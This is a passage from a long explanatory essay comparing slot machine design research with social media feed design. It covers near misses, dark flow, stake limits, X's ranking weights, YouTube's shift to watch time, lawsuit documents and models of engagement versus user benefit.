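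There is better evidence that near misses affect people in the moment. Most of the studies in the review that measured skin responses found larger ones after near misses than after other losses. In one study, people with damage to the insula, a brain region involved in bodily feelings and emotion, did not feel the extra motivation to play that near misses usually produce. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* (Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues, 2022) tested 270 young Swedes and also found stronger heart and skin responses to near misses than to complete misses. The responses also depended on whether the symbol stopped just before or just after the payline. Because of an equipment failure, the skin measurements included no participants with high scores for gambling problems.

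In *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, Palmer (2022) repeated several influential experiments with online volunteers. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), who had registered their plans in advance, later published the work as *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*. Near misses made people want to continue, and made them start the next spin sooner and bet more on it. Faster play and larger bets could cost a player money without lengthening the session, since the expected hourly loss rises with both speed and stake.

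Most earlier studies found near misses unpleasant but motivating, which fits Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. But Palmer found that people rated near misses more positively than complete misses, which makes that interpretation less certain.

An urge to continue may also not lead to more gambling. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, gave 138 people custom-made scratch cards, then let them take their winnings home or risk all of them on another card. Near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of people who bought the extra card. Players can also learn to be less drawn to near misses. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost".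 Eye tracking showed that the "loss" group afterwards paid less attention to near misses. It is unclear whether they would also have gambled less with real money, because they were playing with virtual credits.

### The machine zone

Mollie told Schüll that playing was like being in the eye of a storm, with the machine clear in front of her and the rest of the world spinning around her. Other players describe a trance and say they want to be left alone in it. Some gamblers with serious problems told Dixon's group that playing slots was the only time they weren't thinking about the sadness in their lives.

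Researchers who call this state dark flow usually measure it with five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", which players rate from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They measure gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, nine questions about the past year with a total score from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

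Among the 136 regular players with the force sensor, dark flow correlated strongly with gambling problems. The correlation was 0.57 when they bet on 20 lines and 0.49 when they bet the same amount on one line, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dark flow on the 20-line game also correlated with symptoms of depression (0.51). Dixon and his co-authors suggest that frequent small payouts keep depressed players' minds off painful thoughts, and that this relief brings them back.

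*Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 110 patrons who played a slot machine simulator in the lobby of a casino in Brantford, Ontario. Each patron played 300 spins on a 20-line game and 300 on a single-line game. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back about 92 percent. The 20-line game had 40 wins and 63 disguised losses, while the single-line game had 16 larger wins and no disguised losses. After every 50 spins, the experimenter asked what the player had been thinking about.

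| | 20 lines | 1 line |
|---|---|---|
| Average dark flow (0 to 4) | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Thoughts on the game (out of 6 checks)* | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| Negative mood (0 to 4)* | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Positive mood (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Preferred this game | 75.5% | 19% |

*These rows compare only the game each person played first, because the order of the games affected the answers.

The 20-line game held people's attention better and left them in a less negative mood, but it was no more enjoyable. The difference in dark flow was tiny and only just statistically significant. So most people may prefer the 20-line game because it is less boring.

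The link between dark flow and gambling problems was also much weaker this time, at about 0.20 for the 20-line game. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other, while 0.20 means about 4 percent. The link between dark flow and depression disappeared. Kruger and colleagues suspect that their questions kept interrupting players' absorption in the game. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the stronger result is the right one. In both studies, people who already had gambling problems may also have been more prone to becoming absorbed.

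Players' accounts and the measurements both indicate that some people become deeply absorbed, and that people with gambling problems do so more than others. It is less clear that extra lines and disguised losses cause much of this absorption, since people also reported dark flow on the plain single-line game. Losing track of time fits the description of weakened reflection, but none of the five statements is about whether the player would have wanted to stop.

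### Speed, and how much design explains

Faster games cost players more per hour because they allow more bets, but they don't necessarily weaken players' control. In *The impact of video lottery game speed on gamblers*, Ladouceur and Sévigny (2006) had occasional players use a game that took either 5 or 15 seconds a round. People on the fast version played more rounds and underestimated the number by more, but they were no more likely to lose control over time or money. In a later experiment, reported in *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game* (2022), Newall and others found that slowing the game reduced spending.

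Britain now requires each spin on an online slot to take at least 2.5 seconds, and its rules also target games that celebrate a payout smaller than the bet as if it were a win. The speed limit still allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. Harrigan and Dixon timed Ontario's video slots at about 1,200 spins an hour when players didn't use the stop button, so the British limit mainly prevents the very fastest play.

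Not every feature that looks manipulative matters. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) let 990 British slot players keep a £5 bonus or gamble it at 30 pence a spin. Players offered a choice of four visual themes didn't play longer than those given a single theme. Although the game had 30 disguised losses and 26 wins in 100 spins, 259 people didn't play at all, the median was 12 spins, and only ten people played to the end.

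The experiment excluded anyone who scored above 7 on the severity index, to protect them. This problem is common in gambling research, because ethical experimenters have the most reason to exclude the people whose behaviour matters most to the argument. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak similarly asks other researchers to test problem gamblers before anyone generalises from the students.

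Newall and colleagues also discuss an analysis by Auer and Griffiths of more than 40,000 customers of an online casino. Eight design features explained only 7.7 percent of the variation in how many bets people made. This is a reason not to assume that design controls players' behavior, but it doesn't measure the total effect of design. If every game in a casino had the same two-second spin, speed would explain none of the differences between players, even though slowing all the games might make everyone stop an hour earlier. A feature can also have a large effect on a small group of customers but little effect on the average one.

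### Who provides the money

Estimates of how much gambling revenue comes from problem gamblers vary widely. Harrigan (2010) told a gambling commission in New Hampshire that problem gamblers provided 60 percent of Ontario's slot revenue. Kruger and colleagues cite a calculation by Williams and Volberg that they accounted for 24.1 percent of Ontario's revenue from government-sponsored gambling. Grant and Provost say problem gamblers make up 0.5 to 2 percent of adults but often provide 40 percent or more of total revenue.

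Some of these figures conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different products. The 24.1 percent includes lottery tickets and other games as well as machines, and Williams and Volberg put the share higher for machines alone. None of the figures is for online slots alone.

Researchers usually make such estimates from surveys. They ask people how much they lose and whether they have symptoms of problem gambling, then work out what share of the reported losses comes from people with symptoms. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 machine players. Fifty are problem gamblers, who report losing an average of $400 a month, and the other 950 report losing an average of $30. The problem gamblers account for $20,000 of the $48,500 in reported monthly losses, or 41 percent.

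Small changes can move that figure a lot. If the fifty problem gamblers lost twice what they reported, their share would be 58 percent. If two of them had each lost $5,000 and the survey had missed those two, their share would be 26 percent. Heavy gamblers may be hard to reach and may not know how much they have lost, especially if they remember disguised losses as wins.

The total losses attributed to problem gamblers also depend on how the category is defined. In Kruger's sample, 13 of the 110 casino patrons scored as problem gamblers and another 15 as moderately affected, so including the second group would more than double the number of people counted. The index asks whether people have bet more than they could afford, so heavy losses help to put someone in the group whose losses the researcher then adds up.

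Operators' account records contain every bet, so they don't rely on players' memories, but they don't show which customers would rather have stopped. Combining the records with a survey would be better, if customers with gambling problems were willing to answer it.

Despite these difficulties, a very small share of adults clearly provides a large part of machine revenue. The proportion of revenue is uncertain enough that 25 percent and 60 percent could both be reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

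The *Lancet Public Health* Commission on gambling (2024) estimated that gambling disorder could affect about 16 percent of adults and about 26 percent of adolescents who use online casino or slot products. The products may not have caused all of this harm, because people who already gamble heavily may seek out the fastest games. The commission still argued that governments should treat gambling as a public health problem and regulate the products instead of relying on customers to be careful.

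### When governments removed or changed the machines

Norway provided an unusually direct test of whether people with a strong urge to gamble would simply move their losses elsewhere if one product were removed. It stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and removed the machines altogether in July 2007. A state company later introduced a smaller number of replacements with built-in spending limits.

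Lund (2009), in *Gambling behaviour and the prevalence of gambling problems*, surveyed Norwegians who had played the old machines. After the July ban, they gambled less often and reported fewer problems, with no sign that they had generally switched to other games. This is some of the best evidence that the supply of machines affects how much people gamble, since the players' personalities presumably didn't change when the ban took effect.

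The evidence from Norway's 2007 ban on gambling machines isn't conclusive. A group chosen because its members gamble will tend to include some people going through an unusually bad time, who would have cut back somewhat even without the ban. There was also no control group that kept its machines. And few people could gamble on their phones in 2007, so a similar ban today might push more players online.

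Britain changed the stakes instead. Customers at betting-shop terminals could bet up to £100 on roulette every 20 seconds until April 2019, when the government cut the maximum to £2. The shop keeps an average of 2.7 percent of each bet on single-zero roulette, so the expected loss for someone betting the maximum at full speed fell from £486 an hour to less than £10.

But the same terminals also offered slot games with a £2 maximum stake and a spin every 2.5 seconds. If such a game returned 90 percent, someone playing at the maximum stake and speed would lose an average of £288 an hour. A customer could undo much of the protection by switching games. Some apparently did, because the shops' takings from slot-style games rose after the cut. The increase replaced only part of the lost roulette income, and total takings from the terminals fell. It is harder to tell whether customers also moved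 to gambling on their phones, particularly because the pandemic closed the shops less than a year later.

In 2025 Britain extended stake limits to online slots, with a maximum of £5 a spin from April and £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 from May. Operators' takings from online slots in the following months were still higher than a year earlier. The market was already growing and might have grown faster without the limits, so the increase doesn't show that they failed. But a £5 limit doesn't protect someone who bets 50 pence a spin for hours. At 1,440 spins an hour and a payback of 90 percent, that person can expect to lose £72 an hour.

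## How feeds are built to hold attention

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer or come back more often. According to *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), the average TikTok user spends 137 minutes a day in the app, up from 27 in 2019, and visits it about eight times a day. That is roughly 17 minutes a visit. Most of the familiar features of a feed increase the total time by making visits longer or more frequent.

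### Fewer places to stop, more reasons to return

Websites used to divide long lists into pages, and a reader who reached the bottom had to click to see more. With infinite scroll, the app loads the next posts while the reader is still looking at the current ones, so the reader never reaches the bottom. *A Comparative Analysis of Supportive Navigation on Movie Recommenders* (2023) recommends infinite scroll for showing the breadth of a catalogue quickly, but also notes that people "aren't naturally halted when scrolling", so they scan more and pay less attention to each item.

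Autoplay removes the stopping point at the end of a video. Netflix starts the next episode after about five seconds unless the viewer stops it. One person interviewed by University of Chicago researchers felt a need to "race to turn it off". On TikTok, a video repeats until the user swipes, which immediately starts another.

Notifications prompt users to return to the app. Some carry news the user would want, such as a message from a sister. Others are about a stranger's popular post, so the app can send them even on days when nobody has written to the user.

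With pull-to-refresh, a user drags the top of a feed down and lets go, and new posts may appear. Someone who has seen the latest posts has reached a sensible place to stop, but the gesture lets them check for more instead.

Visible like counts mainly affect the person who posted. Likes arrive over hours, so the amateur photographer from the photo-sharing app has a reason to check several times a day. In 2021 the psychologist Björn Lindström and others analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that the timing of posts fitted a standard model of learning from rewards, with people posting sooner when likes had been coming in faster. Likes are therefore a real incentive, but people also learn from rewards in ordinary activities such as telling jokes or baking for neighbours.

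### From thousands of posts to one feed

These features keep people moving through the feed, and a ranking system decides what they see there. Large recommender systems generally pick a manageable set of items from a huge collection and then score them (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026, in *Agentic AI*). The best place to see the details is X, formerly Twitter, which first published much of its ranking code in 2023.

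The early releases were missing large parts of the code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the working code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. In August 2026 X released far more, including how much weight each kind of response gets, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code.

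When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system does roughly the following:

1. It gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer put the number at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has responded to before.
2. It removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that other software has flagged as unsafe. Some of this filtering happens after the scoring.
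3. It predicts responses. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute its author and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions.
4. It combines the predictions into one score for each post.
5. It adjusts the scores and puts the posts in order. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 percent of its score, for example, and posts from strangers keep 75 percent. The system selects 50 posts, shows about 35 and fits advertisements between them.
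6. It learns from the result. The user's latest responses affect which candidates it gathers next time, and records of many users' responses help to train the prediction model.

The score in the fourth step is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight the company has given that response. The ranking objective, the quantity the system is built to maximise when it orders items, is therefore a weighted combination of predictions about engagement, meaning behaviour the platform can count.

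### Ranking two posts

Suppose the nurse with the early shift opens X in bed, and the system compares a photo of aubergine seedlings from a gardener she follows with a stranger's claim that nurses are overpaid. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights from August. The August weight for tapping "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), a user's commentary on successive releases of the code. The probabilities are invented.

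| Response | Weight | Seedlings: probability | Seedlings: points | Pay claim: probability | Pay claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.150 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 1% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Total | | | 0.257 | | 0.424 |

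The stranger's post loses a quarter of its score, but its final score of 0.318 is still higher than that of the gardener's photo of seedlings. The nurse is more than seven times as likely to like the photo, but she is four times as likely to argue with the stranger. If she does argue, the system has new evidence that she responds to posts like this, and her reply looks much the same in the data whether she enjoyed writing it or lay awake afterwards.

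*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will respond to a post in a given way, not the number of people who have already done so. Many users wrongly concluded from X's weight of −234 for a report that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare responses get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise hardly affect the score.

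Each second that the model predicts someone will spend on a post also adds 0.004 points. Going by the coefficients alone, 25 predicted seconds add as much as a 2 percent chance of a reply.

X also changes the weights often. Mick reports that by early December 2026, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. With the other weights in the table unchanged, the seedlings would now score 0.307 and the pay claim 0.277 after its discount, so the nurse would see the gardener's post first. Mick also found labels that would remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, but couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. The Knight First Amendment Institute had welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

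A change in weights that reverses the order of two posts may barely affect the feed as a whole. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and simulated it on posts about the 2024 American election. X had since cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 and set the weight of a quotation to 5 as well. In the simulation, these changes left the order of posts almost the same, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. Li and Gao think that adding up the responses matters more than the exact weights, because many quick taps can then make up for a lack of thoughtful replies.

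### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted the same whether the viewer stayed or left in disgust.

Suppose 100 people see a lurid thumbnail, and ten click and watch for an average of 30 seconds. Another 100 see a plainer one, and four click and watch for six minutes. The lurid video gets five minutes of viewing in total and the plain one gets 24, so a system that ranks by watch time will promote the plain video even though it gets fewer clicks. The system will also favour a version padded to twelve minutes over the six-minute one if people watch the padding.

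YouTube made this change to its suggested videos in March 2012. The company said on its blog that it wanted people to spend more time watching, and that it had a lot of growing to do before it could become "the most important media in more people's lives". Later that year it extended the change to search and described the early results as "less clicking, more watching". Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, told BW Businessworld that the switch was scary because the company was deliberately cutting the number it had worked to raise.

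Goodrow argued that people's time is precious to them, so spending more of it on YouTube is a sign that they get more value from the site. Mollie's hours at video poker show how that inference can fail. Gamba and colleagues describe a commercial motive that fits the same facts, since longer sessions leave more room for advertisements. A company can have both motives, and the public record doesn't settle how much each one mattered.

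Watch time then grew by 50 percent a year, according to YouTube's account in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Viewers watched about 130 million hours a day in 2012 and more than 500 million within a few years. Smartphones and faster connections were spreading at the same time, so the new objective can't explain all of the growth. By 2019 YouTube was working on further measures of quality, but it wouldn't tell Fortune (2019) whether it had stopped using watch time as an objective.

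### Experiments that change one feature

The cleanest way to test a design feature is to turn it off for some users and change nothing else. Brennan Schaffner and others did this for autoplay in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), with 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States. According to Gadget Hacks, people who turned autoplay off watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, and their sessions were about 18 minutes shorter.

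The pause between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. That adds less than a minute of waiting for someone watching three episodes, so waiting can't account for 18 minutes. Apparently people used the gap to decide to stop. Schaffner told the University of Chicago that platforms like Netflix try to leave viewers few opportunities to do anything else.

This is better evidence of engineered compulsion than any single experiment on slot machines, because it measures time spent and the intervention was so slight. But the sample was small, at 76 people, and participants gave mixed answers when the researchers asked whether they would turn autoplay back on, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. Some of them may therefore endorse autoplay as a convenience, even though it makes them watch more.

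Better recommendations had a much smaller effect than autoplay in a field experiment at Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that they raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent, or about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours daily, and the number of days with any viewing by 0.21 percent. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the experiment tested a single improvement to an already good system. The paper cites an estimate that returning to the main recommendation method of ten years ago would cut days with viewing by 4 percent.

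Trials of notifications have mostly measured how people feel. In 2019 Nicholas Fitz and others published a two-week experiment with 237 people in India. Those who received their notifications in batches three times a day reported better moods, more attention and more control over their phones than those who received them as usual. Those who received none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something. In a later experiment by Cynthia Dekker and others, people who turned notifications off for a week didn't use their phones less or check them less often. Notifications may therefore interrupt people more than they cause long sessions, at least among people who already check their phones out of habit.

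Like counts have also turned out to matter less than their critics expected. After Instagram tried hiding them, its head, Adam Mosseri, said in 2021 that this had changed people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company had thought it would. Instagram then let users choose whether to hide the counts. Mosseri was summarising private company data, and an average over all users could miss a larger effect on someone like the photographer.

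### What the companies' own documents contain

Companies run many more of these experiments than outsiders can. Lawsuits in the United States have made some of the results public, along with emails and staff chats. Plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of the passages, often from documents that remain sealed, so the quotations are worth separating from the descriptions around them.

In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and blacked out parts of the complaint so poorly that reporters could read them. According to NPR, TikTok had determined that a user forms a habit after 260 videos. The state's investigators wrote that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. That estimate rests on two assumptions made by the investigators, not TikTok. They treated a habit as an addiction, and they assumed that each video lasts eight seconds, a length they had given as an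 example of how short a video can be.

Other passages in the Kentucky complaint are stronger evidence against TikTok. They quote the company's own research, which found that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects". When TikTok tested a tool to help teenagers limit their time, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote in a chat, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss. TikTok answered that the Kentucky complaint picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context, and it pointed to its default screen-time limits for teenagers.

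A court filing by American school districts, unsealed in November 2025, quotes a Meta researcher who wrote that Instagram "is a drug" and a colleague who replied, "We're basically pushers." These remarks are banter between researchers and are weak evidence of what the company had decided to do.

The same filing discusses Meta's 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users. According to the school districts, 3.1 percent had a severe addiction to social media and another 55 percent had a mild one. Meta's researchers published only the smaller figure, as an upper bound on "problematic use". Both figures depend on where researchers set the threshold, and people counted as having a mild problem may only have used Facebook for longer than they intended. Even so, 3.1 percent of Facebook's American users would be several million people. Meta said the filing relied on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed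 opinions.

The clearest evidence about intent comes from emails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals for raising the time people spent in Meta's apps by double-digit percentages. The plaintiff's lawyer showed them to Mark Zuckerberg at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. Zuckerberg agreed that Meta once had such goals and said it had since changed its approach. YouTube, the other defendant, argued that it is a video service and not social media. The jury found both companies liable.

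The documents show that companies set targets for time spent and had research on users who struggled to stop. That supports a stronger charge than the trade-show talk about time-on-device did. The documents don't show that anyone deliberately relied on those users to meet the targets.

### How far the slot machine comparison goes

Critics often call the phone a slot machine in the pocket. A person pulling down to refresh a feed looks a little like a gambler pulling a lever, and neither knows what will come up. Feeds and slot machines both have few natural breaks and take almost no effort to keep using.

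However, the unpredictability has different sources. A slot machine's designer chooses how often it will pay, whereas a feed's engineers try to put the most engaging items first. Goodrow's ideal was a television that always had on "the show that you would be most likely to watch". If the engineers fully succeeded, there would be no dull posts between the good ones. Feeds are unpredictable largely because predictions of what will engage people are imperfect and people post different things every day.

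Some disappointing refreshes have a technical cause. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X can reuse posts for three minutes after scoring them, so someone who refreshes again within that time may get much the same feed. Accidental rewards can form a habit as well as planned ones, but a feed's resemblance to a casino's pattern of payouts doesn't show that its designers set out to copy it.

The two products differ more sharply when it comes to money. People who have lost money at a machine have a reason to keep playing in the hope of winning it back. Scrolling can take up a night's sleep, and over years perhaps a good deal more, but users don't have to cash in their life insurance to keep reading posts. On the other hand, gamblers stop when they run out of money, while the nurse needs some other reason to put the phone down.

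A slot machine also gives every player the same odds, whereas a feed adapts to each user. Adapting makes a feed more useful, because it can learn that someone likes cooking videos, but may also make it harder to resist, because it can learn what keeps that person awake. The ranking formula has no obvious counterpart to the virtual reel. Misleading thumbnails come closest, and YouTube switched to ranking videos by watch time partly to get rid of them.

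Finally, a feed carries things that people want for their own sake. A gambler who gives up the machines may miss the machine zone, but someone who gives up a social network can lose touch with cousins abroad or miss the notice that school is closed. This makes it harder to tell how much of the 137 minutes is compulsion. It also makes Norway's remedy a poor model, because the country could remove its slot machines without cutting anyone off from their friends. For a feed, it makes more sense to start with the features that people don't need for keeping in touch.

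## Why engagement is a poor guide to what users want

Even a company that sincerely wanted to serve its users would have to find out what they want, and it has vast records of what they do but very few of what they think about it afterwards. Defenders of ranking by engagement usually argue that this hardly matters, because people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. On this view, a nurse who watches videos until half past one in the morning has shown that she prefers them to sleep, so a system that gets more of her time is serving her better. Defenders add that anyone who disagrees has to explain how they know what she wants better than she does.

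There is evidence for this defence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and on published and leaked experiments. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over three months those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on chronological feeds from 2016, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one raised their engagement.

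Time spent might rise only because a feed is hard to put down. But several platforms told the workshop that people with chronological feeds were also less likely to keep coming back. Return visits are better evidence than time spent that users value algorithmic feeds, because people often decide to open an app before they are absorbed in it.

People tend to keep whatever setting they find, so the low rate of opting out of algorithmic feeds is weaker evidence for their defenders than it looks. In 2022, between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter's users had opted out. At Meta, 0.72 percent of users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

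### Two selves at one screen

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's model of a feed puts the platform in the host's position, where it aims only to make its users happy but can see only what they do.

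In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v) is the average benefit the reflective self gets from an item while it is still interested.
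- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item draws the impulsive self into having one more.
- The outside option (W) is the benefit of spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.

At first the reflective self is glad to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the session continues for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring no benefit and each costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

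Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose each video is worth 3 points to a nurse while she is interested, and spending the same time asleep is worth 1 point. The company that runs her video app is considering one change to the feed that would make videos harder to stop watching, and another that would find more videos she would choose to watch.

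| | Span | Moreishness | Videos she wanted | Extra videos | Total | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More to interest her | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Both changes lengthen her average session from six videos to nine, but one cuts her benefit by a third and the other raises it by two-thirds. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell them apart.

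If the company kept raising moreishness, the nurse's sessions would lengthen until they averaged 15 videos, when her benefit would be zero. If it raised moreishness any further, she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that changes, the feed that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest that this may be why people who announce they are quitting a platform are often its heaviest users.

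In the model, a return visit is also weak evidence of how much a user values the platform. The nurse comes back whether her sessions are worth 15 points or 1, because either is better than nothing. This assumes, in the platform's favor, that her reflective self decides when to open the app and correctly forecasts the session's value. If she opens it out of habit or because of a notification, she can keep returning even when the sessions leave her worse off.

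### When time and benefit rise together

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user. Suppose livelier editing makes videos both harder to leave and more worth watching, so that their value rises steadily from 3 points towards 3.8 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. With the span at 0.8, the nurse's benefit is 10 points with no moreishness and 11 when moreishness is 0.5. Her benefit then falls to 9.2 when moreishness is 0.8 and to zero at about 0.93, when her sessions average almost 19 videos. If a company began with dull videos and kept making changes that lengthened sessions, it would help her at first and then harm her. Session length would rise throughout, so the company couldn't use it to tell when the harm began.

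People can also spend more time on a site while benefiting less, even when they feel no inner conflict. Suppose nothing on a video site tempts viewers to watch more than they want to, and a viewer who wants to fix a tap can watch either short lessons or padded ones. The short lessons take five videos and give the viewer 10 points of benefit, while the padded ones take ten videos and give 5. When YouTube switched to watch time as its measure, it created a risk of favouring the padded lessons, even for viewers with perfect self-control.

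Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with items of lower value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as they could get. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a salad bar, where a host can safely refill whatever runs out.

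The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. This fails for the woman whose parents taught her that all rest is sloth, because her reflective self undervalues television. The model also keeps tastes fixed, so it can describe how users act against their values but not how those values change. And it shows only that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company; whether it does in practice depends on what is in the feed.

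### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, and participants rated all the tweets in random order. The latest tweets reflect people's own choices about whom to follow, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds.

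The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Algorithmic compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
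| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. It made readers happier but also angrier.

The second-last row somewhat supports the defence, since people preferred the algorithm's choices overall. But the preference was tiny, while the algorithm had a large effect on how much people read. For political tweets, people liked the algorithm's selection less than a plain list of recent tweets.

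Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and people felt happier reading it. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a reader wanted equally by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

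This third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. A platform would have thousands to choose from, perhaps including civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they rated tweets for a paid survey rather than during ordinary browsing.

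Replies may explain part of the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 X users' answers to a questionnaire about their values with their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to fit their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to go against them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the conflict appeared mainly in replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of users' interactions. People were using replies to argue with posts they disliked.

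The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation. He said the company knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. He also said the company had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts.

### Asking people what they want

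Companies have known for years that engagement is a poor guide to what users want. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said that they already surveyed users about individual posts. Too few people answer these surveys for a platform to rank feeds directly by the answers, so it trains a model to predict how each user would answer about each post and adds the prediction to its ranking formula. One platform reported that its predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

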